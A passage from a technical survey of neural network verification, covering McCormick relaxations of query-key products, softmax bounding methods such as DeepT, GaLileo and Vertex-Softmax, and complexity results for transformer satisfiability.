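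Replacing the activations of a trained network without retraining it can change its behaviour considerably. Hard tanh differs from tanh by up to 0.238. In the running example, using hard tanh makes the output 2x − x = x for inputs up to 0.5, so the converted network reaches 0.5 and violates the claim f < 0.31, which the original satisfies. The developer would have to retrain the network after the replacement or use piecewise-linear activations from the start.

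There seems to be no general figure for how much accuracy a network loses when piecewise-linear activations replace smooth ones, and the loss probably depends on the task and the architecture. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, hoped that developers would design architectures and verification tools together. He did not consider the restriction to piecewise-linear activations serious, because networks at the time often used no others. Transformers have since made GELU and softmax common. Piecewise-linear replacements exist for both, including sparsemax for softmax, but attention also multiplies input-dependent values together, and replacing the activations does not remove those products.

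## Products of two variables in attention and gated units

Tarski's algorithm can decide queries about ReLU networks that also multiply two input-dependent quantities, but it is far too slow for networks of practical size. Verifiers instead enclose each product between planes, much as they enclose activations between lines.

### Where the products arise

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token (a word or an image patch): a query q, a key k and a value v. All three are linear functions of the layer's input. The score that relates token i to token j is

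sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ₁·kⱼ₁ + … + qᵢd·kⱼd) / √d

where d is the number of coordinates. Softmax turns the scores of token i into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer's output for that token is the weighted average of the value vectors. The layer therefore multiplies queries by keys and then weights by values. With 32 tokens and 64 coordinates, a single attention head computes 32 · 32 · 64 = 65,536 products for the scores and as many again for the outputs.

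Gated units also contain products. In an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, one sigmoid gate multiplies the old memory and another multiplies the new information, each with values between 0 and 1. SwiGLU, a feedforward layer common in large language models, applies Swish to one linear function of the input and multiplies the result by another linear function of the input.

Division can also be treated as a product. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) bound x/y by bounding 1/y and then multiplying by x. Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation, and they removed this division from the networks in their main experiments because the bounds were tighter without it. Accuracy stayed similar.

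### Why no finite split makes a product linear

If y is fixed, xy is linear in x. The curvature appears only when both factors vary, as this identity shows:

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

The product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. If x and y increase by the same amount, only the first square changes, and the product curves upwards. If one increases while the other decreases by the same amount, only the second square changes, and the product curves downwards. The surface z = xy is therefore a saddle, neither convex nor concave. Its tangent planes cut through it, so they are neither lower nor upper bounds.

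In any box where both factors vary, their product curves upward in some directions and downward in others. Splitting the box gives smaller boxes with the same saddle shape, so no finite number of splits makes the product linear in every box.

### The McCormick bounds

Let x lie between x₀ and x₁, and y between y₀ and y₁. The differences x − x₀, x₁ − x, y − y₀ and y₁ − y are never negative, so multiplying one of the first two by one of the last two gives a number that is at least zero. Expanding the four possible products gives two planes below the surface and two above it:

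| Product that is at least zero | Resulting bound |
|---|---|
| (x − x₀)(y − y₀) | xy ≥ y₀x + x₀y − x₀y₀ |
| (x₁ − x)(y₁ − y) | xy ≥ y₁x + x₁y − x₁y₁ |
| (x − x₀)(y₁ − y) | xy ≤ y₁x + x₀y − x₀y₁ |
| (x₁ − x)(y − y₀) | xy ≤ y₀x + x₁y − x₁y₀ |

*Extended formulations for convex hulls of graphs of bilinear functions* (2017) credits these inequalities to a 1976 paper by McCormick. *Convexification of bilinear terms over network polytopes* (2023) notes that together they give the convex hull of the surface over the box. No convex relaxation of a single product on a box is therefore tighter.

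The derivation also gives the error. The first lower plane lies exactly (x − x₀)(y − y₀) below the surface, and the second lies (x₁ − x)(y₁ − y) below it. The smaller of these two gaps counts, because the verifier can use whichever plane is higher. Let a and b be the side lengths of the box. Multiplying the two gaps gives

(x − x₀)(x₁ − x) · (y − y₀)(y₁ − y) ≤ (a²/4)·(b²/4)

so the smaller gap is at most ab/4. It reaches this value at the centre of the box. The same holds for the upper planes.

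On [0, 1] × [0, 1], the bounds are max(0, x + y − 1) ≤ xy ≤ min(x, y). They are exact at all four corners. At the centre, the product is 0.25 and the bounds are 0 and 0.5.

### One plane per side

Linear bound propagation needs a single linear expression at every step. If a verifier kept both planes for every product, the number of combinations of planes would double with each product. A linear-programming solver can handle both planes at once, but a transformer has so many products that the linear programs would be very large.

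The 2020 method of Shi and colleagues therefore keeps only the first lower plane and the first upper plane in the table. Propagation then takes little computation, but the worst gap rises from ab/4 to ab. On [0, 1] × [0, 1] the remaining bounds are 0 ≤ xy ≤ x. At (1, 1) the lower bound is 0 although the product is 1, and at (1, 0) the upper bound is 1 although the product is 0.

They prove that no other single plane has a smaller average gap. For the lower plane, this follows because the average of a plane over a box equals the mean of its heights at two opposite corners. A valid lower plane cannot exceed xy at (x₀, y₁) or (x₁, y₀), so its average is at most (x₀y₁ + x₁y₀)/2, which is ab/4 less than the average of xy. The second lower plane has the same average gap, so the choice between them is arbitrary by this measure.

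The choice can still greatly affect the final bound. On [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the first upper plane, x − y + 1, reaches 3 at (1, −1), and the second, −x + y + 1, reaches 3 at (−1, 1). Their average is the constant 1, which is the product's maximum.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on small transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. They looked for the largest distance they could certify that the embedding of one word, the vector that represents it, can move without changing the classification. For comparison, they searched the vocabulary for the closest word that changed the classification. The table shows average Euclidean distances over ten Yelp reviews.

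| Attention layers | Certified by interval arithmetic | Certified with single planes | Closest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The planes are far better than intervals, but the certified distance falls as layers are added. It is 48% of the distance to the closest such word with one layer and 7% with three. The products cause only part of this loss, since the method must also bound softmax and the other nonlinear functions. The true limit may also be lower than the last column shows, because a point that is not a word could change the label at a smaller distance.

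### The error in one attention score

Suppose the query and key in an attention score each have 64 coordinates, and every entry lies in an interval of width 0.1. The McCormick gap for each product is at most 0.1 · 0.1 / 4 = 0.0025 on each side. The gaps add up to at most 64 · 0.0025 = 0.16, or 0.02 after dividing by √64 = 8. With only one plane per side, these bounds rise to 0.64 before the division and 0.08 after it.

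These errors are small, but they grow with the square of the interval width. If the intervals are 1 wide, the score can be wrong by 2 on each side with two planes and by 8 with one plane. Softmax then exponentiates the score, so overestimating it by 2 multiplies its exponential by about 7.4.

### BuFFeT: choosing between the two planes

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, present a verifier called BuFFeT that uses both planes without giving up linear propagation. Let U₁ and U₂ be the two upper planes. The smaller of them is

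min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

For any α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz. Replacing the ReLU with this lower bound gives a single valid upper plane:

(1 − α)·U₁ + α·U₂

The lower planes combine in the same way. Setting α = 0 gives the planes of the 2020 method, and α = 1 gives the other two. The largest gap is ab times the larger of α and 1 − α, so setting α = 1/2 reduces it from ab to ab/2. The average gap is ab/4 for every α.

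Shi and colleagues had already added the same mixture of planes, with adjustable weights, to α,β-CROWN as part of their work on GenBaB. BuFFeT adds the ReLU form, which allows existing rules for bounding ReLUs to be used for products.

One version, r-BuFFeT, borrows such a rule. It computes the range of U₁ − U₂ and sets α to 0 if the range extends further below zero than above it, and to 1 if it extends further above. However, the formula in the paper computes this range from the same limits on q and k that define the planes, so the range is always −ab to ab and the rule gives no basis for choosing between the planes. The results of r-BuFFeT differ from those of the 2020 method, so the program probably computes a narrower range or resolves ties in favour of α = 1.

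The other version, o-BuFFeT, adjusts every α by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the margin, and stops as soon as the bound is positive. In one example, o-BuFFeT took about 800 steps to prove robustness that the 2020 method could not prove.

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with the 2020 method on ten models. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, trained on either Yelp or SST, a collection of film reviews. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. Each model had 140 tasks, for a total of 1,400. Each task was to find the largest change to one word's embedding that the method could certify.

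With one layer, all three methods certified similar distances. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified up to 1.8 times the distance of the 2020 method, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT the best improvement was about 2.7 times. r-BuFFeT did worse than the 2020 method in a few cases, and o-BuFFeT did worse on one task. The table shows the average time per task on SST.

| Model | 2020 method | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
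|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

Across all ten models, o-BuFFeT took between 34 and 97 times as long as the 2020 method. The main comparison omits α,β-CROWN, which can optimise the same mixture, so it does not show whether BuFFeT improves on the best existing tools.

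A smaller experiment combined o-BuFFeT with a tighter relaxation of softmax on the three-layer SST model. At a fixed distance, o-BuFFeT alone improved the lower bound on the margin by an average of 0.46%, the softmax relaxation by 1.18%, and both together by 1.61%. The two methods therefore complement each other, but the gains were small.

### Spatial branching

Better planes cannot reduce the gap at the centre of the box below ab/4, so a verifier has to split the box to get more precision. Halving the interval of one factor reduces the gap to ab/8, and halving both gives four boxes, each with a gap of ab/16. Splitting the box is called spatial branching because it divides the ranges of continuous variables, whereas ordinary mixed-integer branching fixes integer variables.

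Splitting one factor's interval is enough for convergence, because the product is linear when that factor is constant. In attention, each query entry multiplies the matching key entry of every token, so with 32 tokens, one split of a query entry tightens the bounds on 32 products. But a query has 64 entries, and halving each entry's interval once gives 2⁶⁴ boxes.

Many global optimisation solvers build on McCormick's relaxation, according to *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (2015). To minimise a function that contains products, such a solver typically uses branch-and-bound. A linear program with the McCormick bounds gives a lower bound on the function over each part of the region, and the lowest value found so far is an upper bound on the minimum. The solver stops when this value and the smallest remaining lower bound differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

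The gaps shrink to zero as the boxes shrink, so the solver finds the global minimum to within the tolerance. If the function is a network's margin, this decides the query whenever the absolute value of the minimum margin exceeds the tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary when the margin is zero. For example, x² + y² − 2xy ≥ 0 is true because the left side equals (x − y)². But on a square box of width w centred on the line x = y, the upper bound on 2xy is w²/2 too high at the centre. Even with exact values for both squares, the solver's lower bound is at most −w²/2, which is negative for any box size.

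A mixed-integer solver can also handle all the pieces at once. *Inference in a class of optimization problems* (2019), a work on statistical inference, divides a product into K pieces with separate McCormick bounds and lets the solver choose among them. This turns the product into mixed-integer linear constraints but increases the number of variables from 2 to 4 + 3K. If the pieces divide one factor's range equally, the gap falls to ab/(4K).

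When GenBaB splits a factor of a product, it chooses the split point by the volume between the upper and lower planes. For a product alone, the midpoint is always best, because the volume is proportional to the square of each side length. The best point can be elsewhere if the factor also enters another function, as in an LSTM, where the memory value enters both a product and a tanh.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on small vision transformers with ReLU feedforward layers. They selected difficult CIFAR-10 images in the same way as for the feedforward networks and again allowed pixel changes of up to 1/255. The table shows how many of these images each method verified.

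| Layers and heads | No splitting | ReLU splits only | All nonlinear functions | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Splitting made a large difference, nearly all of it from splitting the ReLUs. Also splitting the products and the other curved functions added only one or two images per network.

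### Products that share factors

McCormick bounds are the tightest possible for one product, but this does not carry over to a sum of products. Two queries and two keys give four products in each coordinate. Suppose all four entries lie between −1 and 1, and a later layer combines the products as

q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ − q₂k₂

When q₁, q₂, k₁ and k₂ lie in [−1, 1], each product in the sum q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ − q₂k₂ can reach 1 or −1, so bounding the products separately gives an upper bound of 4. The true maximum is 2. The sum equals q₁(k₁ + k₂) + q₂(k₁ − k₂), which is at most |k₁ + k₂| + |k₁ − k₂|, or twice the larger of |k₁| and |k₂|. The relaxation is loose by a factor of two because it allows combinations of product values that no single choice of queries and keys can produce.

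Bounding products separately sometimes causes no loss, even when they share a factor. For xy₁ + xy₂, with all three variables varying independently in their intervals, the separate bounds give the convex hull of the sum. *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* characterises the functions for which this happens and bounds the loss for the others.

The McCormick relaxation loses further precision when the factors are linked. *Convexification of bilinear terms over network polytopes* studies products in which one set of factors is non-negative and sums to 1, as attention weights do, and the other set represents flows through a network of routes. In this setting, the relaxation no longer gives the convex hull, and its bounds are often poor.

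Suppose a small attention layer has two tokens with weights p and 1 − p, and both have the same value v, with p and v between 0 and 1. The output is pv + (1 − p)v = v, whatever the weights are. But at p = v = 0.5, the McCormick bounds allow each product to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so they allow any output from 0 to 1.

Multiplying the constraint that the weights sum to 1 by v restores the missing information, because it forces the two products to add up to v. A linear-programming solver can use this constraint directly. For linear bound propagation, rewriting the output before bounding it is simpler. With two values v₁ and v₂, the output is v₂ + p(v₁ − v₂), which contains one product instead of two. If the values are equal, the product disappears and the bound is exact.

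## Bounding softmax

Softmax is harder to bound than a one-input activation such as tanh, because each of its K weights depends on all K scores:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))

With two scores, softmax is a sigmoid of their difference, p₁ = σ(s₁ − s₂), so the sigmoid's linear bounds apply directly. Longer sequences need different bounds. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *GaLileo* that handling every combination of convex, concave and mixed ranges would take up to 3ⁿ cases for n scores.

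### Why separate bounds lose precision

Suppose an attention layer averages three tokens with the values 0, 1 and 2, and each exponentiated score e^(sⱼ) lies between 1 and 2. Each softmax weight then lies between 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.2 and 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5.

With only these limits, the verifier can prove only that the average is at least 0.2·1 + 0.2·2 = 0.6. But the weights must sum to 1, so the first would have to be 0.6, which is above its limit. Adding the sum constraint gives the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and raises the bound to 0.7. These weights are also impossible, because the first exponentiated score would have to be 2.5 times the third, and the true minimum is 0.75.

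The loss is most obvious when all three values are 1. The average is then always 1, but the separate limits allow anything from 0.6 to 1.5.

### Composing bounds for exp, sum and reciprocal

The 2020 method of Shi and colleagues splits softmax into simple steps. It bounds each exponential with a chord above and a tangent below, adds these lines, bounds the reciprocal of the sum in the same way, and multiplies the result by the bounds on e^(sᵢ). Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(sᵢ) first makes the multiplication unnecessary. For two scores with z = s₂ − s₁, this gives

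p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^z)

Let z lie between −2 and 2. The tangent to e^z parallel to its chord is about −2.9 at z = −2, so the computed lower limit of 1 + e^z is −1.9. The real denominator is always above 1, but its computed range contains zero, so the reciprocal has no bound over that range. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) identifies this as the reason such compositions fail on wide score ranges.

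The usual remedy is to move the tangent's touching point to at most one unit above the lower end of the interval, here z = −1. This keeps the line from going negative but leaves it far below the exponential at the other end. At z = 0, where p₁ is 0.5, the composed upper bound is 0.912, which is looser than the constant bound σ(2) ≈ 0.881, the largest possible weight.

The Chebyshev paper avoids the reciprocal. For three scores, it writes p₁ as σ(−L), where L = ln(e^(s₂ − s₁) + e^(s₃ − s₁)). The sigmoid is bounded for every L, so a loose range for L cannot cause the same failure.

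### DeepT and the sum constraint

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier that represents the network's values as a zonotope. In a zonotope, each quantity is a constant plus multiples of shared noise symbols, which usually range independently over [−1, 1]. Two quantities that contain the same symbol vary together, which separate intervals cannot express. DeepT also allows groups of symbols whose combined magnitude is bounded, so it can describe perturbations measured by Euclidean distance.

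DeepT also enforces the constraint that the weights sum to 1. For example, two weights between 1/3 and 2/3 could have the form

p₁ = ½ + ε₁/6 and p₂ = ½ + ε₂/6

The two weights sum to 1 only if ε₂ = −ε₁. Substituting −ε₁ for ε₂ removes one symbol, and any later layer that adds the two weights gets exactly 1.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the effect of this constraint in polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of noise symbols. Averaged over three samples, the constraint reduced the looseness of the bounds from 1.10 to 0.70 for the smallest perturbation and from 4,481 to 656 for the largest. Requiring the centred values in layer normalisation to sum to zero had a much larger effect for the largest perturbation, reducing the looseness to 8.3. Interval arithmetic gave 76.6, so polynomial zonotopes without constraints were much looser than plain intervals.

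Bonaert and colleagues report that the distances DeepT certified were on average 28 times those of the earlier state of the art. Later comparisons are less favourable, partly because the 2020 method has two versions. *GaLileo* describes DeepT as more precise but slower than the version that combines forward and backward propagation. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepT with the fully backward version and concludes that DeepT is faster but does not verify more.

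### Convex bounds

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the linear bounds with curved ones. A convex solver can use any convex lower bound and any concave upper bound, so the bounds don't need to be linear.

They construct two pairs of bounds. The exponential-reciprocal pair keeps the steps above but uses straight lines only where the curvature is wrong. The log-sum-exp pair starts from the logarithm of the weight:

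ln p₁ = s₁ − ln(e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))

The right-hand side is concave, so it can serve as its own upper bound, and only the final exponential has to be bounded by a chord. Wei and colleagues prove that the resulting upper bound is always tighter than the one from the exponential-reciprocal pair. They prove the corresponding result for the lower bound only in the case of two scores.

The two-score example shows the differences. The table gives each upper bound on p₁ at z = 0, where the true value is 0.5.

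| Upper bound | Value at z = 0 |
|---|---|
| composed lines | 0.912 |
| largest possible weight | 0.881 |
| exponential-reciprocal | 0.790 |
| log-sum-exp | 0.665 |
| best line for the sigmoid | 0.527 |

The last row uses the tangent through an endpoint of the sigmoid, as for any S-shaped activation. This bound is much tighter than the new bounds, so the new bounds are only worth using with three or more scores.

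In a test on ensembles of five MNIST networks, using the curved bounds directly increased the solver's time per image from 11 seconds to about 92. For the largest perturbation, it lowered the upper bound on the ensemble's average log loss only from 0.726 to 0.690.

For attention layers, Wei and colleagues therefore replace the curved bounds with tangent planes, which linear bound propagation can use. This approximates softmax linearly once instead of after every step. They tested the planes on three MNIST classifiers with attention, using the first 500 test images and pixel changes of up to 5/256. The last column shows results for a variant that first subtracts the score with the highest midpoint, so that the exponentials lie on a flatter part of the curve.

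| Network | Composed lines | Exponential-reciprocal | Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 67.8% | 79.2% | 73.8% | 81.2% |
| medium | 30.0% | 62.4% | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| large | 13.0% | 29.4% | 29.6% | 41.2% |

On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the gain was at most 2.2 percentage points.

### GaLileo's one-step planes

*GaLileo* also avoids the intermediate steps. A softmax weight rises with its own score and falls with all the others, so it is smallest at the corner of the score box where its own score is lowest and the others are highest. The lower plane equals the weight at that corner. Along each edge leading away from the corner, the plane's slope is the smaller of the tangent's slope at the corner and the slope of the chord along that edge.

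As printed, this formula can give an invalid bound. Take two scores with s₁ between 1 and 3 and s₂ between −3 and −1. At the corner where p₁ is smallest, it equals σ(2) ≈ 0.881, and moving along either edge raises it to σ(4) ≈ 0.982. The plane adds both increases, so its lower bound at the opposite corner is 1.083, although no softmax weight can exceed 1. The true combined increase is smaller than this sum because the sigmoid flattens.

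In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues report certified distances up to 2.91 times those of the 2020 method. Some of these certificates may be false unless their program uses a different formula.

### Vertex-Softmax

All these methods bound softmax first and then combine the bounds with the token values. Vertex-Softmax, by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, instead finds the exact minimum of the weighted average for given values and score intervals.

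Let cⱼ be the value of token j and yⱼ = e^(sⱼ) its exponentiated score. If every score except sᵢ is fixed, the average is

(cᵢ·yᵢ + A) / (yᵢ + D)

where A is the sum of the other products cⱼ·yⱼ and D is the sum of the other yⱼ. The derivative with respect to yᵢ is (cᵢ·D − A)/(yᵢ + D)². Its numerator does not contain yᵢ, so the average only rises, only falls or stays constant as yᵢ increases. Moving yᵢ to one end of its interval therefore never makes the minimum worse. Doing this for each score in turn leads to a corner of the box.

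A box with K scores has 2^K corners, but most of them cannot minimise the average. Raising a token's score moves the average towards that token's value. At the minimum, tokens with values below the average must therefore have their highest scores, and tokens with values above it their lowest. If the tokens are sorted by value, this leaves K + 1 candidate corners, one for each place where the scores can switch from highest to lowest. For 32 tokens, that is 33 corners instead of about 4.3 billion.

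In the example with values 0, 1 and 2 and exponentiated scores between 1 and 2, there are four candidates:

| Tokens with the highest score | Exponentiated scores | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1, 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| first | 2, 1, 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| first and second | 2, 2, 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| all | 2, 2, 2 | 6/6 = 1 |

The minimum is 0.75. No sound method that uses only the values and the score intervals can prove a higher bound, because some scores in the box produce exactly this average.

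In a real attention layer, the values also depend on the input, so the verifier uses a lower bound for each cⱼ. This is sound because the weights are never negative, but the result is no longer exact.

### How much Vertex-Softmax helps

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on small MNIST classifiers that divide each image into patches, then apply one attention layer and a linear classifier. They compared it with CROWN, without optimised lines or splitting. Pixels range from 0 to 1, and the percentages cover only images that the network classifies correctly.

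| Task | Largest pixel change | CROWN | Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The 16-token results average three training runs, with up to 1,000 images per run for two digits and 500 for ten. The 49-token result averages only two runs. With ten digits, the verifier must prove that the correct class beats nine others, and it certified almost no images at 0.03.

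The comparison with stronger methods is closer. On 24 trials with a small synthetic attention block, Vertex-Softmax certified 15, while α-CROWN and a branch-and-bound verifier with a ten-minute limit each certified 12. Vertex-Softmax took 0.03 seconds per trial, compared with 1.5 seconds for α-CROWN and 268 seconds for branch-and-bound. On a block with several attention heads and a residual connection, α-CROWN certified 41.0% of the images at a perturbation size of 0.03, while Vertex-Softmax certified 33.7%.

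Synthetic tests also compared Vertex-Softmax with the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues. With Vertex-Softmax, the gap between the proved margin and the smallest margin found by an attack was 13% smaller for 4 tokens and 20% smaller for 128. Most of the gap remained even though the softmax step was exact.

### When the scores are correlated

Vertex-Softmax is exact only if the scores can vary independently within their intervals. In a real network, all scores in a row share the same query and depend on the same input, so many combinations the intervals allow never occur.

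Suppose two tokens have values 0 and 1, and both have score 4x for an input x between 0 and 1. Because the scores are equal, both weights are always 0.5, and so is the weighted average. The verifier, however, uses only the range of each score, which is 0 to 4. Vertex-Softmax sets the first score to 4 and the second to 0, and returns a lower bound of σ(−4) ≈ 0.018. This is the exact minimum over the box of possible scores, but it is far below the network's true output of 0.5.

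A linear bound can do better here, even though it is looser over the box. The average is σ(s₂ − s₁), and on [−4, 4] the best line that stays below the sigmoid and meets it at the right endpoint is about 0.400 + 0.145·(s₂ − s₁). When the verifier substitutes 4x for both scores, their difference is zero and the lower bound is 0.400.

Correlation between scores does not always loosen the bound. If the scores were x and −x, with x between −1 and 1, the network would reach the worst corner and the bound would be exact. For complete attention blocks, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compute both the CROWN and Vertex-Softmax bounds for each competing class and keep the better one.

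They also measured the remaining losses on tiny networks. With a single attention row, ignoring the correlation between scores loosened the bound by 0.048, and using separate lower bounds for the values loosened it by another 0.157. With two rows, ignoring the score correlation loosened the bound by 0.228, and minimising each row separately loosened it by 0.151. Tighter bounds on the query-key products, such as those of Liu and colleagues, narrow the score intervals but do not restore the correlation.

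Bounding score differences would help, because two scores in the same row differ by q·(k₂ − k₁)/√d, a single dot product with the shared query. In the two-token example, this difference is always 0, so each softmax weight is exactly 0.5. However, Vertex-Softmax accepts only an interval for each score.

Splitting the input also reduces the loss, but slowly. If x lies between 0 and w, the bound in the example is σ(−4w). For small w, this is about w below the true value, so halving the input range only halves the error. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) also classifies interval bounds for attention as first-order in this sense, and says that nobody has established the corresponding rate for linear bound propagation or zonotopes in transformers.

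## Exact verification of whole transformers

Exact verification of a transformer can mean either of two problems. In the first, the number of tokens is fixed and their embeddings vary within intervals, so the query is a formula about real numbers. In the second, the input can be a token sequence of any length, and the verifier must decide whether the transformer accepts some sequence with a forbidden pattern, which is a question about a formal language.

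### Inputs of a fixed length

For a fixed number of tokens, a verifier can write a transformer as a formula in the same way as a sigmoid network. Attention adds products, which Tarski's algorithm can handle. Softmax adds exponentials, which raise Tarski's open problem of whether the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable. If that theory is decidable, then so is exact verification of deep sigmoid networks and of transformers that combine softmax with ReLU, Swish or the tanh version of GELU.

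If a transformer contains no exponentials, its formula consists of polynomial equations and inequalities, so the query belongs to ∃ℝ and is decidable.

Allowing a tolerance removes the theoretical difficulty here too, because the theorem of Gao and colleagues guarantees a δ-complete procedure for every fixed length, though that procedure may be slow.

### Inputs of any length

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which read a whole sequence and return one result. An encoder accepts a sequence if its output at the last token is 1, and the satisfiability problem is to decide whether it accepts at least one sequence. Checking many properties reduces to this problem. For example, if an encoder should accept a text only when every key from some list is directly followed by a permitted value, a violation is an accepted text in which some key is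 not directly followed by one.

They prove that no algorithm solves the satisfiability problem for encoders with the following features:

- Attention uses hardmax, which divides the weight equally among the tokens with the highest score and gives the others none.
- Each token's embedding contains its position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i.
- The dot product of query and key may pass through a small ReLU network before it becomes the score.

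The proof uses a tiling problem, which consists of a finite set of tile types and rules for which tiles may be neighbours in a row or in a column. The problem is to decide whether tiles can fill rows of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a given first and last tile. No algorithm can decide this in general, because the rows can record the successive steps of any computer program.

An encoder can read the rows as one long sequence and check the rules. For instance, the sequence a b c d e f stands for the rows a b, c d and e f, so the tile below c is e, two places later. In general, if the rows have length m, the tile below a given tile comes m places later.

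An attention head can look up that place. If the target position is t, the dot product for the token at position j can equal j − t, and two ReLUs turn this into −|j − t|. That score is highest at j = t, so hardmax selects only that token. Four layers are enough for the whole check. Two calculate each token's row and column, one tests the rules, and the last collects the results.

The numbers in this construction grow only slowly with the sequence length n, so the problem stays undecidable even if the encoder can use only about log n bits per number. It becomes decidable if the sequence length is bounded, because a program can then try every sequence.

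Fixed-width numbers also make the problem decidable if the position embeddings repeat at a fixed interval. Sälzer and colleagues show that any very long accepted sequence can be shortened by cutting out parts that do not affect the output. An encoder that accepts anything therefore accepts some sequence of at most exponential length, so a program only has to search up to that length.

In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) obtain a higher complexity for a simpler model. Each attention head selects only the token with the highest score, taking the leftmost or rightmost in a tie. The model has no position embeddings, but masks can restrict a head to earlier or later tokens. For these transformers, satisfiability and deciding whether two transformers accept the same sequences are both EXPSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems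 solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

Their proof also uses tiles, but it puts a binary counter before each tile in the sequence. A transformer whose size is polynomial in N can check that an N-bit counter always increases by one and returns to zero after the last column, so it can enforce rows of 2^N tiles. An attention head finds the tile in the same column of the previous row by selecting the most recent token with the same counter value. Some small transformers of this kind accept no sequence shorter than about 2^(2^N) tokens.

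| Input length | Arithmetic | Attention and position information | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | exact, or about log n bits | hardmax, position and running sum | undecidable |
| at most n, with n counted as n symbols | output computable in polynomial time | any | in NP |
| at most n, with n written in binary | output computable in polynomial time | any | in NEXPTIME |
| unlimited | fixed width | softmax or hardmax, periodic positions | in NEXPTIME |
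| unlimited | fixed width | arbitrary position embeddings | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| unlimited | rational weights or fixed precision | one token per head, masks, no positions | EXPSPACE-complete |

The two problems with a length limit are complete for their classes if the encoders include those from the undecidability proof.

The NEXPTIME result for periodic positions is consistent with the EXPSPACE result because the encoders of Sälzer and colleagues have no masks. Without a mask, an encoder with periodic positions cannot distinguish the order of two tokens that are a whole number of periods apart, whereas a masked head can.

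Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the complexity falls to NEXPTIME if every head can select only earlier tokens and takes the leftmost in a tie. They also suggest looking for further classes of transformers that cannot encode such large counters. Worst-case results do not establish whether trained models ever contain such counters.

Sälzer and colleagues left open whether their undecidability result also holds for softmax. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, Sälzer and others proved in 2026 that it does if the precision is finite but has no upper limit, even without position embeddings.

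None of these results shows that verification is undecidable for a deployed model, which has a maximum context length and stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits. They also don't rule out incomplete verifiers, which may leave some queries unanswered.

### A sparsemax transformer as a quadratic program

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, came close to exact verification of a whole transformer by replacing softmax with sparsemax. Like softmax, sparsemax turns scores u₁, …, uₙ into non-negative weights that sum to 1, but it can set some of them to exactly zero:

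pᵢ = max(uᵢ − τ, 0)

The threshold τ makes the weights sum to 1. If the s highest scores receive positive weights, τ is the sum of those scores minus 1, all divided by s. For the scores 1, 0.8 and −0.5, the two highest receive positive weights, so τ = (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

As long as the same tokens have positive weights, s is constant and every weight is a linear function of the scores. There are finitely many sets of tokens, so sparsemax is piecewise-linear. For two scores t and 0, the first weight is 0 up to t = −1, then (t + 1)/2 until t = 1, and 1 after that. Softmax gives σ(t), which differs by up to 0.27, so replacing softmax with sparsemax in a trained model can change its behaviour. Liao and colleagues trained their networks with sparsemax from the start.

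The transformer is still not piecewise-linear, because attention multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. Liao and colleagues therefore encode it as a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, which they pass to the Gurobi solver. The program uses binary variables for the ReLUs and sparsemax and quadratic constraints for the products.

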